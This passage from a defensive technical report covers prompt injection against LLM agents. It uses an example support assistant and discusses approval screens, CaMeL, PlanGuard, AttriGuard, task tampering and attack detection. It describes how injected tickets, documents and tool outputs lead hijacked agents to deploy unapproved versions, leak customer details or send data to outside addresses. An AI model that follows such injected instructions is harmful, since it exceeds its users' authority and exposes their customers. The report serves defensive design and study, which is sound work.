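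A credential's lifetime matters as well as its scope. At Cline, a token that expired when its job ended would have been useless by the time someone published the unauthorised release. But a short lifetime doesn't prevent damage during the job. Protecting PocketOS's database would have required a token with a narrower scope. Issuing a credential for each task also requires running another service, which can become a target.

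Jobs that strangers can influence should have their own caches, accounts and secrets, as the shared cache at Cline showed. This separation will slow builds and give the company some duplicate infrastructure to maintain. For the example assistant, the most important separation is between the pipeline's service account and the secret store. The account needs the secrets for installing software, but it can currently also read the customer database's password. Separation fails if two jobs still share something nobody listed, so the reviewer should repeat the search for indirect connections after the change.

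### Outgoing traffic and limits on volume

Restricting the addresses an agent can connect to makes stolen data harder to send out. This matters even when the team can restore every file, because "disclosure has no undo" (UT Austin slides). Someone has to maintain the list of permitted addresses, and legitimate work will stop whenever it needs an address that isn't on the list.

Attackers can still send stolen data through permitted addresses. EchoLeak used an approved Microsoft service, and the Copilot attack used GitHub itself. The example assistant would send customer details through its own email function, which the company can't block without losing the replies. The company can prevent most of this leak by limiting which records the assistant can look up. The company should also remove links and images from the replies to prevent a leak like EchoLeak's.

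Rate limits can cap the damage. If the assistant could look up only five records per ticket, 100 malicious tickets would expose at most 500 customers, the number assumed earlier for the disclosure path. Spending limits do the same for an agent that can issue refunds or buy cloud services. Both will sometimes block legitimate work on a busy day. An attacker can also stay below the limit and file more tickets.

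### What an approver has to see

Unlike removing a tool, requiring human approval leaves an action possible if a second party agrees to it. In the study by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex could bring about all 599 outcomes with full access and 597 in a mode that asks for approval, but in that mode 279 of the outcomes required a second party's agreement. The value of that agreement depends on what the second party sees.

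Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to decide whether to approve an agent's requests. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected note gets the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request appears harmless by itself.

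Each participant used one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

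Providing more information produced the clearest gain. Whether arranging that information helped further is uncertain, because the interval around the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points included zero. With even the best screen, about a quarter of the unsafe requests got through, and decisions took twice as long as with the short description.

Many real approval prompts resemble the weaker screens. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

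For a deployment, the approver should see:

- the service and the exact version, taken from the request that the pipeline received;
- the version now running, and which of the two is older;
- the developer's approval and the fault it refers to;
- the ticket behind the request, and the fact that someone with a trial account wrote it;
- whether the team can undo the deployment, how long that takes and what it can't restore.

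The last item follows a recommendation in *Let the Agent Do It?* that permission systems make clear whether an action is reversible. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for the paper.

The agent's summary is weak evidence for any of these items, because after a hijack the attacker may be dictating the summary as well as the action. On the direct path the attacker doesn't need to, because the assistant has already accepted the old version as the fix. Its summary would probably read "Deploys the fix for this ticket", which is what a busy approver hopes to see. Hossain and colleagues therefore take their evidence from a separate recorder that logs the agent's actual calls. They also tie each approval to the arguments the person reviewed, so nobody can change the version afterwards.

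### Approval fatigue

People who approve requests all day tend to stop examining them. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weak evidence on its own because most prompts probably concern safe commands. The company also commissioned an experiment that replaced one prompt during a coding session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

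Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Even so, neither point easily explains the drop during a session, and the low starting rate suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem.

Hossain and colleagues' participants did much better, but half of the requests they saw were malicious, which would keep anyone alert. A support department might see one attack a year, so its approvers will probably perform more like Anthropic's testers.

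If an approver stopped 13.6% of the malicious deployments, the 43% estimate for 100 malicious tickets on the deployment path would fall only to about 41%. If the approver stopped 75.8%, as participants did with the best screen, it would fall to about 19%. Both calculations assume that the approver refuses a bad request but doesn't follow it up. In practice, a developer who noticed one would probably investigate the ticket, and the attacker wouldn't get all 100 attempts.

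One option is to let users settle most permission questions in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved each action separately, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote standing rules that allowed, prohibited or required approval for a type of action, such as spending money.

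The rules reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of unrequested activity blocked was 20 percentage points lower than with separate approval. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what they were asked about. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules. Fewer prompts therefore don't guarantee more careful decisions, and a rule cuts an attack path only if it prohibits an action.

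An automated reviewer avoids the fatigue that affects human reviewers, but it is still a classifier, and an attacker can look for requests it misses. In adversarial tests with Apollo Research, Anthropic's check missed 12% of attacks at first and 7% after improvements. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Keeping approval for rare, irreversible actions

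Human approval is most useful for decisions that are too important to automate and rare enough for a person to examine. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a suitable order of checks, in which fixed rules first refuse dangerous actions, other rules then allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The rules sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo it.

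Suppose the example assistant answers 300 tickets a week and proposes three deployments. If it asked for approval of every lookup, edit and reply, the three requests that could take down the service would be hard to notice. If it asks only about deployments, a developer can reasonably spend ten minutes on each. Claude Code's users also reject larger decisions more often. They reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although some of those rejections are surely about technical taste and not safety.

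The company also has to choose the right approver. A support worker already persuaded by the assistant's recommendation would probably confirm the deployment. A developer who knows the versions and hasn't read that recommendation is in a much better position to object.

Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between an approver refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If a developer can block all further deployments connected with a ticket, the assistant can't request a slightly different version a minute later. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may reflect fatigue.

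### The example assistant before and after

The redesigned assistant still reads tickets and still answers customers. It is no harder to hijack than before, but a hijack accomplishes much less:

| Before | After | Paths closed | Paths left | Function lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploys any version or branch | Deploys only a version that a developer has approved for the current fault; the pipeline checks | All six from a ticket to an unapproved version | A ticket persuades a developer to approve a bad version | Deploying branches, and emergency returns to an older version |
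| Looks up and edits every customer record | Reaches only the record of the customer whose ticket it is handling | Putting other customers' details in a reply; editing their records from the attacker's own ticket | An attacker who has taken over a customer's account files a ticket as that customer | Questions that involve several customers |
| Edits contact addresses | Has no function for this | Redirecting password resets | A support worker changes the address by hand after a persuasive ticket | Address changes, which customers make in their own accounts |
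| Sends replies with links and images | Sends plain text without links | Leaking details through an image's address | False advice in the text of a reply | Links to help pages |
| Queries logs while handling tickets | Queries logs in a separate session that can't change anything | A stranger's web request steers an edit or a deployment | A misleading diagnosis that a worker believes | Handling a ticket and reading logs in one session |
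| The pipeline's account reads the whole secret store | The account reads only the secrets it needs for deployment | Taking the customer database's password from the secret store | Malicious code in an approved version misuses the live servers | None |

Removing the address function is still useful once the assistant can edit only the current customer's record, because the assistant also reads the wiki. If an employee has copied an attacker's text there, the assistant may find it while handling someone else's ticket. An instruction to change "this customer's" address would then satisfy the limit on records and change that person's address. Images are a problem for the same reason, since an image in a reply to the right customer could still send that customer's details to the attacker.

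Most of the remaining paths go through a person. They are slower for the attacker and easier to question, but they aren't closed.

### Does restriction remove the agent's value?

People use agents because they don't want to specify every action in advance, so limiting an agent to a short list of permitted actions can make it much less useful. Gemini CLI's Plan mode rules out 476 of the outcomes that the agent's other modes can bring about, many of them ordinary development work. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted its automated check complete about 25% more code changes than other users, though the customers who chose it may have been more productive anyway.

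Some restrictions make an assistant much less useful than others do. Progent's checks on tool arguments kept the agent useful in tests where removing whole tools did not. The company can estimate the effect on its own assistant from the past few months of logs. If no support worker has ever needed to deploy a branch, removing that option won't affect their work. If workers ask about several customers at once every day, the limit on records will interfere with their work, and the company may prefer to allow such questions in a session that doesn't read tickets.

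The objection is much harder to answer for agents that do whatever a user asks. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that no developer can write a policy for each of such an agent's tasks, which leaves the job to a user who may know nothing about security. The problem is harder still for agents that operate a browser or a whole computer, because a click has no arguments that a program can easily check. A click on "Confirm" could close a pop-up or delete a database.

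The company can still choose where such an agent runs. A coding agent can have a shell and install packages without asking anyone if it runs on a temporary machine with no production credentials and no cache shared with release jobs. If it breaks something, it can start again. Its work would reach production only as a proposed change, which a developer reviews before the pipeline accepts it.

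## Preventing the hijack from choosing the action

Removing tools limits what a hijacked assistant can do, but the assistant still reads a stranger's ticket and then decides which of its remaining tools to call. Several newer designs separate these two steps by letting untrusted content supply data for a task, such as a fault description, but not determine the tool calls.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted content, it must be "impossible" for that content to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can guarantee this with current models, so their designs limit the tasks an agent can do.

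### A plan fixed before reading

The simplest design has the agent plan first and read afterwards:

1. A model receives the user's request, without any outside content.
2. It writes a list of tool calls.
3. An ordinary program carries out the list and refuses any other call.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss. The plan has two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that emails the boss. An attacker who wrote a calendar entry can't add a third call, and he can't change the recipient because the user named the recipient in the request. He can change the text of the email, because it comes from the calendar.

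The list of actions has to be specific. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits only to using one command to find files and another to move them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

The example assistant has the same difficulty. If the plan is only to read a ticket and answer it, no deployment can happen. But if the plan includes "deploy the fix", the version to deploy isn't decided until the assistant has read the ticket, and the attacker wants to choose that version.

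### Two models with different access

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes values between them by name.

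To summarise an email, for example, the privileged model sends the controller a request to fetch it. The controller stores the text as VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model requests that the controller display VAR2. It never receives either text, so an instruction in the email can't affect its choices. The controller may pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if it can check the answer completely, for instance when the answer must be one of five fixed categories.

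Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It is harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains another flaw, which researchers at Google DeepMind found later. For example, a user asks the assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can write to the notes gets the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead. The document goes to the attacker even though the privileged model chose the right calls in the right order.

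### One ticket through CaMeL

DeepMind's solution, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), keeps the two models and attaches a record to every value. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the record as listing where a value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments' records and allows or denies the call. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, but they are labels on data, unlike Hardy's capabilities, which were tokens that granted access.

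Suppose the company adds CaMeL to the example assistant but keeps the original deployment function and pipeline. A support worker writes, "Deploy the version that fixes ticket 4102 and tell the customer." The ticket falsely lists an old version, 3.1, as the fix. It also contains instructions for the assistant to look up another customer and include that customer's details in the reply.

1. The privileged model receives the worker's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a program that reads the ticket, extracts a version number, deploys that version and sends a reply.
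2. The interpreter reads the ticket and records the ticket's author as the source of the text.
3. The quarantined model receives the text and has to return a version number. It returns 3.1. It can't look up the other customer because it has no tools, and the program contains no such call.
4. The interpreter records the ticket's author as a source of "3.1" too, because that value came from the ticket.
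5. The deployment policy accepts only versions that come from the developers' list of approvals. The interpreter blocks the call.

With the dual-model pattern alone, version 3.1 would have reached the live servers. The record of permitted readers similarly protects the disclosure path. If a task needed a second customer's details, the email policy would block any reply that sent those details to someone not permitted to read them.

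The policy also blocks honest tickets, so the engineers would probably change the tools to look up the approved fix for a given fault. But the fault description also comes from the ticket, so an interpreter that tracks every dependency would treat the result as coming from the customer and block it too. If the engineers relax the policy to trust any approved fix, an attacker can still choose among those fixes by misdescribing the fault. The worker could avoid this by checking the fault himself and naming it in his own request.

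### How well CaMeL works

Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. That figure is hard to judge alone because undefended agents also fail many of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that undefended models completed between 22.7% and 88.7% of the benchmark's tasks.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own defence with CaMeL on AgentDojo. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent's usefulness fell by about 20% compared with an undefended agent, and it used about five times as many tokens.

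Peters-Gill and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents, in which one agent delegates work to several specialists. They ran 949 attacks per model and configuration, with these success rates:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
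| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

This test ran with CaMeL's policies switched off, so the improvement comes entirely from separating the plan from the data. The two strongest models had little room to improve because they already resisted nearly all of these attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's result of zero doesn't show that the model is immune to adaptive attacks.

CaMeL seems to reduce usefulness less as models improve. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Much of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle results it can't inspect. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact format of every tool's output to the tool descriptions before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

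### Six patterns and what each gives up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, which include the fixed plan and the dual-model pattern. CaMeL is their example of code-then-execute.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Requests nobody anticipated, and any use of what an action finds |
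| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading | Changing course after an unexpected result |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents and simple answers |
| Dual-model | One model plans, and another reads without tools | Planning that depends on what a text says, and simplicity |
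| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the untrusted data | Steps that nobody can specify in advance |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query or action | Answers that depend on details in the original prompt |

Unlike the others, context minimisation protects against injections in the user's own prompt. A customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote might add an instruction to grant a huge discount. If the system turns the request into a database query and then deletes the prompt, the instruction is gone before the model writes the quote.

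The patterns can also be combined. For the example assistant, a quarantined model could sort each ticket into one of a dozen categories, and a program could run a fixed procedure for each category. An attacker who manipulated the classification could only get his ticket sorted wrongly. Unusual tickets would go to a person, so the company would lose some of the flexibility it wanted from an agent. It would also have to make sure that no procedure took a dangerous value, such as a version number, from the ticket.

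### Checking whether a call follows from the request

Two defences from 2026 let the agent read and act in the usual way, but check each tool call before it runs.

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) uses a second model that receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and lists the calls the task should need. A program compares the agent's calls with this list. It allows exact matches and blocks any call to a tool that isn't listed. If the tool is listed but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the difference is harmless.

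Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard with one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on the 1,054 cases of the InjecAgent benchmark. They told the agent to obey any command in a tool's output, which is a good test of a defence that shouldn't depend on the agent resisting those commands. PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to zero. The exact-match rule alone also stopped every attack, but it wrongly blocked 27% of harmless cases in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Adding the judging model reduced these errors to about 1% and 3%.

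The zero on InjecAgent is only weak evidence that the defense stops attacks on arguments. Most InjecAgent attacks need tools that the user's task doesn't, so the fixed rule can stop them without the judging model. That model also receives the agent's stated reasons for the call, which an attacker may have influenced. Gong and Deng argue that strict formats for dates and amounts would make it hard to get a malicious argument past the model, but they didn't test an adaptive attack, and many arguments are free text.

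He and colleagues take another approach with AttriGuard, which tests whether the agent would still make a call if the untrusted content had less power to command it:

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. A model rewrites the tool outputs the agent has read. It turns structured data into plain sentences, changes "you should send the report" into a statement about what the text claims, and weakens arguments that make an action seem necessary.
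3. The agent chooses again from the same history, with the rewritten outputs in place of the originals.
4. If the same call appears, it runs. If the function has disappeared, AttriGuard blocks the call. If only the arguments differ, a judging model decides.

None of the fixed attacks succeeded against AttriGuard on AgentDojo and a second benchmark, with four models. The agent became about 3% less useful and used about twice as many tokens as it did without a defence. An adaptive attacker with full knowledge of AttriGuard succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Rival defences that had done well against fixed attacks let through between 29.5% and 82.0% of adaptive attacks. AttriGuard's results are good, although its own developers ran the tests.

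AttriGuard would probably not stop the direct path to the old version. The rewritten ticket would still contain the claim that version 3.1 fixes the fault. An assistant that acted on that claim in the original ticket would probably act on it again, so AttriGuard would allow the deployment call.

### Which guarantees depend on a model

These designs combine fixed rules with model judgements, and a reviewer can count only the rules as cuts.

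| Design | What a program enforces | What depends on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | No call outside the plan | Writing a suitable plan and filling in open values |
| Dual-model | The privileged model never receives untrusted text | Extracting the right value |
| CaMeL | The same, plus a policy check on every call | Writing the program and extracting values |
| PlanGuard | No tool outside the reference list | Writing the list and judging different arguments |
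| AttriGuard | No call whose function disappears in the second run | Rewriting the text, choosing again and judging arguments |

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalizes the guarantee behind CaMeL. Changing data labelled untrusted cannot change any value that tests as trusted, however persuasive the injected text is. The guarantee depends on correct labels. If the engineers mark the customer's display name as trusted because it comes from the company's own database, the guarantee does not cover an injection in that name.

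The guarantee can also fail when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. An injected instruction in the applicant database ended up in the summary, which the first agent included in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also sent an email to an outside address. Every successful attack that remained in their larger test worked this way.

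Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. With this in place, no attack in the test succeeded. Untrusted data could still determine which of the plan's existing branches ran. If the example assistant's plan were "deploy now if the ticket is urgent, otherwise wait for Monday", an attacker could trigger the deployment by claiming that the ticket was urgent.

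### Wrong values in an allowed action

An attacker may not need the agent to do anything outside its task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) calls this task tampering. In one of its cases, a user asks an agent to resolve a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence includes a claim that policy adds $175 for repairs. The agent uses the correct tool and refunds the correct customer, but pays $1,074.99.

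Their definition of an injection therefore depends on the source's authority, not on the wording. The buyer may describe the damage, but he has no authority to set the refund. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason, a false reason would have been misinformation rather than an injection, because the buyer is the proper source for that reason.

Zhang and colleagues built 90 such cases in office work, software maintenance and an online marketplace, and tested five models. The averages for some of the defences were:

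| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| A filter that removes suspected injections | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Progent's policies on tool calls | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent had stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, but it made almost no difference here. In a closer analysis of two models, it blocked only eight of 116 tampered calls. The tampered calls used tools the task needed, and their values had to come from text the agent read during the task.

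The filter did much better overall, but it was weakest against false statements of fact. Attacks that misstated the current situation succeeded 12.1% of the time, compared with 2.4% for attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue. The ticket that presents version 3.1 as the fix makes a false statement of this kind.

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack because Zhang and colleagues wrote policies that required recipients, amounts and similar values to come from trusted fields. But the agent completed only 13.3% of its tasks, which makes it hardly usable and also gives an attacker fewer chances. This result is far worse than the 20% loss on AgentDojo, perhaps because these tasks depend more on what the agent reads. A company should test CaMeL on its own tasks before relying on either figure.

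Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. For the deployment path, the pipeline's check against the approvals list already does this without CaMeL.

### When the instructions are in the document

Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow instructions from a document. AttriGuard (He et al.) excludes such requests, for example "Complete the to-do list in this file", from what it tries to protect. An attacker who can edit the file can add any task without hijacking the agent. PlanGuard has a related limit with "Pay the bill in the email", because its planner can predict a payment but cannot determine the correct amount or payee.

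A fixed plan can't cover the items on a list the agent hasn't read. The agent could show the list to the user and treat each item the user approves as a new request. That works for five items but not for 500, and the user would need to know who wrote each one. The other option is to limit what a document can ask for. For example, a bill might qualify for automatic payment only if the payee is an existing supplier and the amount matches a purchase order.

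"Handle this ticket" is close to this kind of request, because the worker lets the ticket determine what needs doing. The more precisely he states the task, the less of it the ticket determines.

### Writing and maintaining the policies

CaMeL needs a policy for every tool, and someone has to maintain them. The DeepMind paper lists this as a limitation. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says that asking end users to think about policies makes him "deeply nervous". The example assistant has only a few functions, so its engineers could write and review the policies in a few days. Tallam and Miller expect inconsistent and duplicated rules at organisations with hundreds of interfaces. They recommend a shared policy language and three levels of control, with the strictest for irreversible or externally visible actions.

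A policy that examines one call at a time also can't easily express a rule about the whole task, such as "a ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed". Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, translates CaMeL's program into a model of all its possible paths and checks such rules before anything runs. If a rule fails, the privileged model gets an example of the failure and can revise the plan. The check may reject some safe plans because it simplifies how loops behave.

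All of this assumes the user's request is trustworthy. If a support worker pastes a customer's text into the chat, CaMeL treats it as the worker's own words and trusts any version number in it. Pasted text is one of the three routes in the assistant's attack tree, so the company still needs the check in the pipeline. Tallam and Miller also point out that CaMeL doesn't block side channels, which reveal a secret indirectly. For example, if a program contacts a website once for every unit of a secret number, anyone who counts the visits learns the number.

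### Use in products

Tallam and Miller still called CaMeL an academic prototype in 2025. The evaluations by He, Peters-Gill, Zhang and their colleagues all used simulated environments, so they don't show how CaMeL performs with a company's real tools and staff.

The software vendor Archestra discusses the dual-model pattern in a post about building its own product. The post shows commercial interest in the design but is weak evidence of how many customers use it or how well it works for them. A company that buys an agent can ask the supplier whether any model that reads untrusted content can also call tools, and which ordinary program enforces the separation. If the supplier can only point to a model trained to resist injections, the reviewer should treat the hijack as possible and look for a control that blocks the attack elsewhere in the path.

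## Detecting the path in progress and stopping it

The redesigned pipeline deploys only versions that a developer has approved for the current fault, so the deployment path should be closed. The company still needs to detect attacks, because the redesign takes time and somebody may later loosen a check or add a tool. Early detection also limits the damage, because an old version costs the company more every hour it stays on the live servers.

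### What each step leaves behind

Suppose the company still runs the original assistant. A stranger files a ticket that presents version 3.1 as the fix for a fault, a support worker asks the assistant to handle the ticket, and the assistant deploys 3.1. The evidence ends up in several places:

| Step | What it leaves | Where | Often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| File a ticket | The text, the account and the time | Ticket system | Earlier wordings, if customers can edit their tickets |
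| Reach the context | The worker's request and everything the model received | Session log | The ticket's text as the model received it |
| Hijack | No entry of its own | Session log, by inference | The full context needed to infer it |
| Call the tool | The function, its arguments and the result | Tool-call log | The arguments, and the session that made the call |
| Change production | The pipeline run, the account and the installed version | Pipeline log and the cloud provider's audit log | The ticket and the worker behind the request |

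The log has no entry for the hijack because the software that runs the assistant handles a hijacked model's choice of action like any other. An investigator has to infer the hijack by comparing entries. Here, the worker never mentioned a version, the ticket specified 3.1, and the next call requested 3.1. The investigator can make this comparison only if the company kept the text the model received.

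Full contexts contain customers' details, so keeping them creates another store of private data to protect. But deleting them quickly can destroy evidence of an attack before anyone investigates. At Cline, 20 days passed between the injected issue and the unauthorised release, so a company that kept its agents' contexts for only a week would already have deleted the context from the injection.

### One identifier from the ticket to the cloud

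Complete logs are of little use if nobody can connect them. The cloud provider's audit log shows the pipeline's service account installing a version, which the account does for every release. The six agencies' joint guidance describes this problem in its confused-deputy scenario, in which the system "produces audit logs that appear legitimate and delay detection" (quoted in Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*). An investigator could try to match entries by time, but several sessions and releases may fall within the same few minutes.

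The company can avoid this by carrying one identifier along the whole path:

1. When the worker asks the assistant to handle ticket 4102, the software that runs the assistant creates a random identifier. It stores this with the ticket number, the worker's name and the model session.
2. The same software adds the identifier to the record of every tool call in the session.
3. The deployment function sends the identifier to the pipeline along with the version number, and the pipeline stores both in the record of the run.
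4. The pipeline puts the identifier in the name of its cloud session. Amazon's cloud, for example, includes that name in its audit log.

An investigator can then trace the installed version back to ticket 4102 by searching for one string, or start from a malicious ticket and find everything the assistant did while handling it.

Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a design document for agents on the Kubernetes platform, recommends two existing web standards. W3C Trace Context passes an identifier from one program to the next, and W3C Baggage carries further values, such as the IDs of the agent and of the user who delegated the task. An older pipeline may drop the identifier and these values, so engineers should check by following a harmless deployment through all the logs.

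Ordinary software has to attach the identifier. If the model supplied it as an argument, a hijacked assistant could give somebody else's session identifier. The link also breaks when an employee copies the ticket's text into the wiki, because a later session that reads the page has its own identifier. To connect the two sessions, the session log has to record the source of each passage, including the page's revision and the employee who made it.

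### Suspicious text and suspicious sequences

Many detectors look for suspicious text, and their results depend heavily on the test. According to Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* (2026), Agent Threat Rules, an open collection of more than 400 rules, caught 98.0% of one set of real jailbreak attempts, 66.0% of another set of attacks, and none of the attacks in two academic sets, although every rule had passed its own tests. The rules match fixed patterns, so they miss reworded attacks, and the project recommends combining them with sandboxes and human review.

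Text detectors have little to find on the deployment path anyway. "Version 3.1 fixes this" is an ordinary sentence in a support ticket.

The alternative is to look at the order of the agent's actions. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, points out that agents can do harm through a series of individually valid requests, and that a system that evaluates each request in isolation can't detect this. Microsoft gives the example of a Slack token that is fine for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

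For the example assistant, a sequence rule could raise an alert when all of these happen under one identifier:

- The session reads text from someone outside the company.
- It later requests a deployment.
- The requested version is older than the one now running, and the worker's request didn't name it.

Without the last condition, the rule would flag much of the assistant's legitimate work, since the assistant deploys fixes for faults that customers report. An ordinary program can check the whole rule without judging wording, so rephrasing the ticket doesn't help the attacker. However, the rule fails if the assistant recommends version 3.1 and the worker orders the deployment in a new session, because the assistant has read nothing from outside in that session and the worker has named the version himself.

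The company may not need a new product for this. Google Cloud's *Single and multiple event rules in YARA-L* shows how to correlate several events in an ordinary security-log tool. Cisco's Project Quarry is a rule language made for agents. Townsend (2026), in *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*, says it is meant to detect attacks that emerge only across sequences of benign actions. According to Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture*, Cisco released Quarry as open source on 28 October 2026 and says it already runs in Cisco's own security product. That doesn't show how many attacks Quarry catches or how often it raises false alarms.

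Any sequence rule covers only what its author thought of. The attack tree helps here, because each of its paths can become a rule.

### Why most alarms can be false

Imagine a much larger company whose assistant runs 10,000 sessions a day, one of which an attacker hijacks. Its detector catches 95% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. On an average day it raises:

- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 true alarms;
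- 9,999 × 0.01 = about 100 false alarms.

That is roughly 100 false alarms for each true one. People who investigate a hundred benign sessions a day will probably stop looking closely, as approvers do.

Suppose that only 20 of the 10,000 sessions read a public ticket and then request a deployment, and that the hijacked session is among them. If the company applies the same detector only to those 20, it raises on average 0.95 true alarms and 19 × 0.01 = 0.19 false ones, so an alarm is right 0.95 ÷ 1.14 = 83% of the time. The improvement comes entirely from skipping the 9,980 honest sessions that couldn't have been this attack.

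Elastic, a vendor of search and security software, uses a similar idea in a rule listed on detection.fyi. The rule takes alerts that Elastic's security product has already raised on a computer and picks out those in which an AI assistant was running or had started the suspicious program. Analysts can then examine these first.

The 83% is optimistic for two reasons. First, honest deployments resemble malicious ones more than other sessions do, so the detector may make more mistakes among them. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the 19 honest sessions, only a third of its alarms would be right. Second, one hijack a day is far more than most companies should expect. With one a year, the narrowed detector would raise about 73 false alarms a year, and about 1% of its alarms would be right. A person could still check that many alarms carefully, whereas without the filter there would be about 36,500 a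 year.

The filter also misses other attacks. On the disclosure path, the assistant never requests a deployment, so the company needs a separate rule for lookups of customers other than the one who filed the ticket.

### Decoys, first uses and new destinations

A decoy credential is a fake password or key that raises an alert when anyone tries to use it. If no legitimate task needs it, there are hardly any false alarms, however many sessions the assistant runs.

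Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* describes a test by Tracebit, which sells decoys. Tracebit had agents built on five models attack an imitation of a company's cloud account in 152 runs, some with a decoy and some without. The decoys also contained text meant to trigger the models' safety refusals. The agents completed at least one of ten attack paths in 91% of runs without the decoy and 15% of runs with it. Tracebit reports that the decoy alerts went off in all cases. It hasn't tested models with their safety training removed, which an attacker could use.

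Tracebit's agents were told to explore, so they were likely to find a decoy. A ticket that presents 3.1 as the fix gives the assistant no reason to open the secret store, so a fake password there wouldn't detect the direct path. The fake password could detect an attacker who took over the pipeline's service account and started trying the passwords they found.

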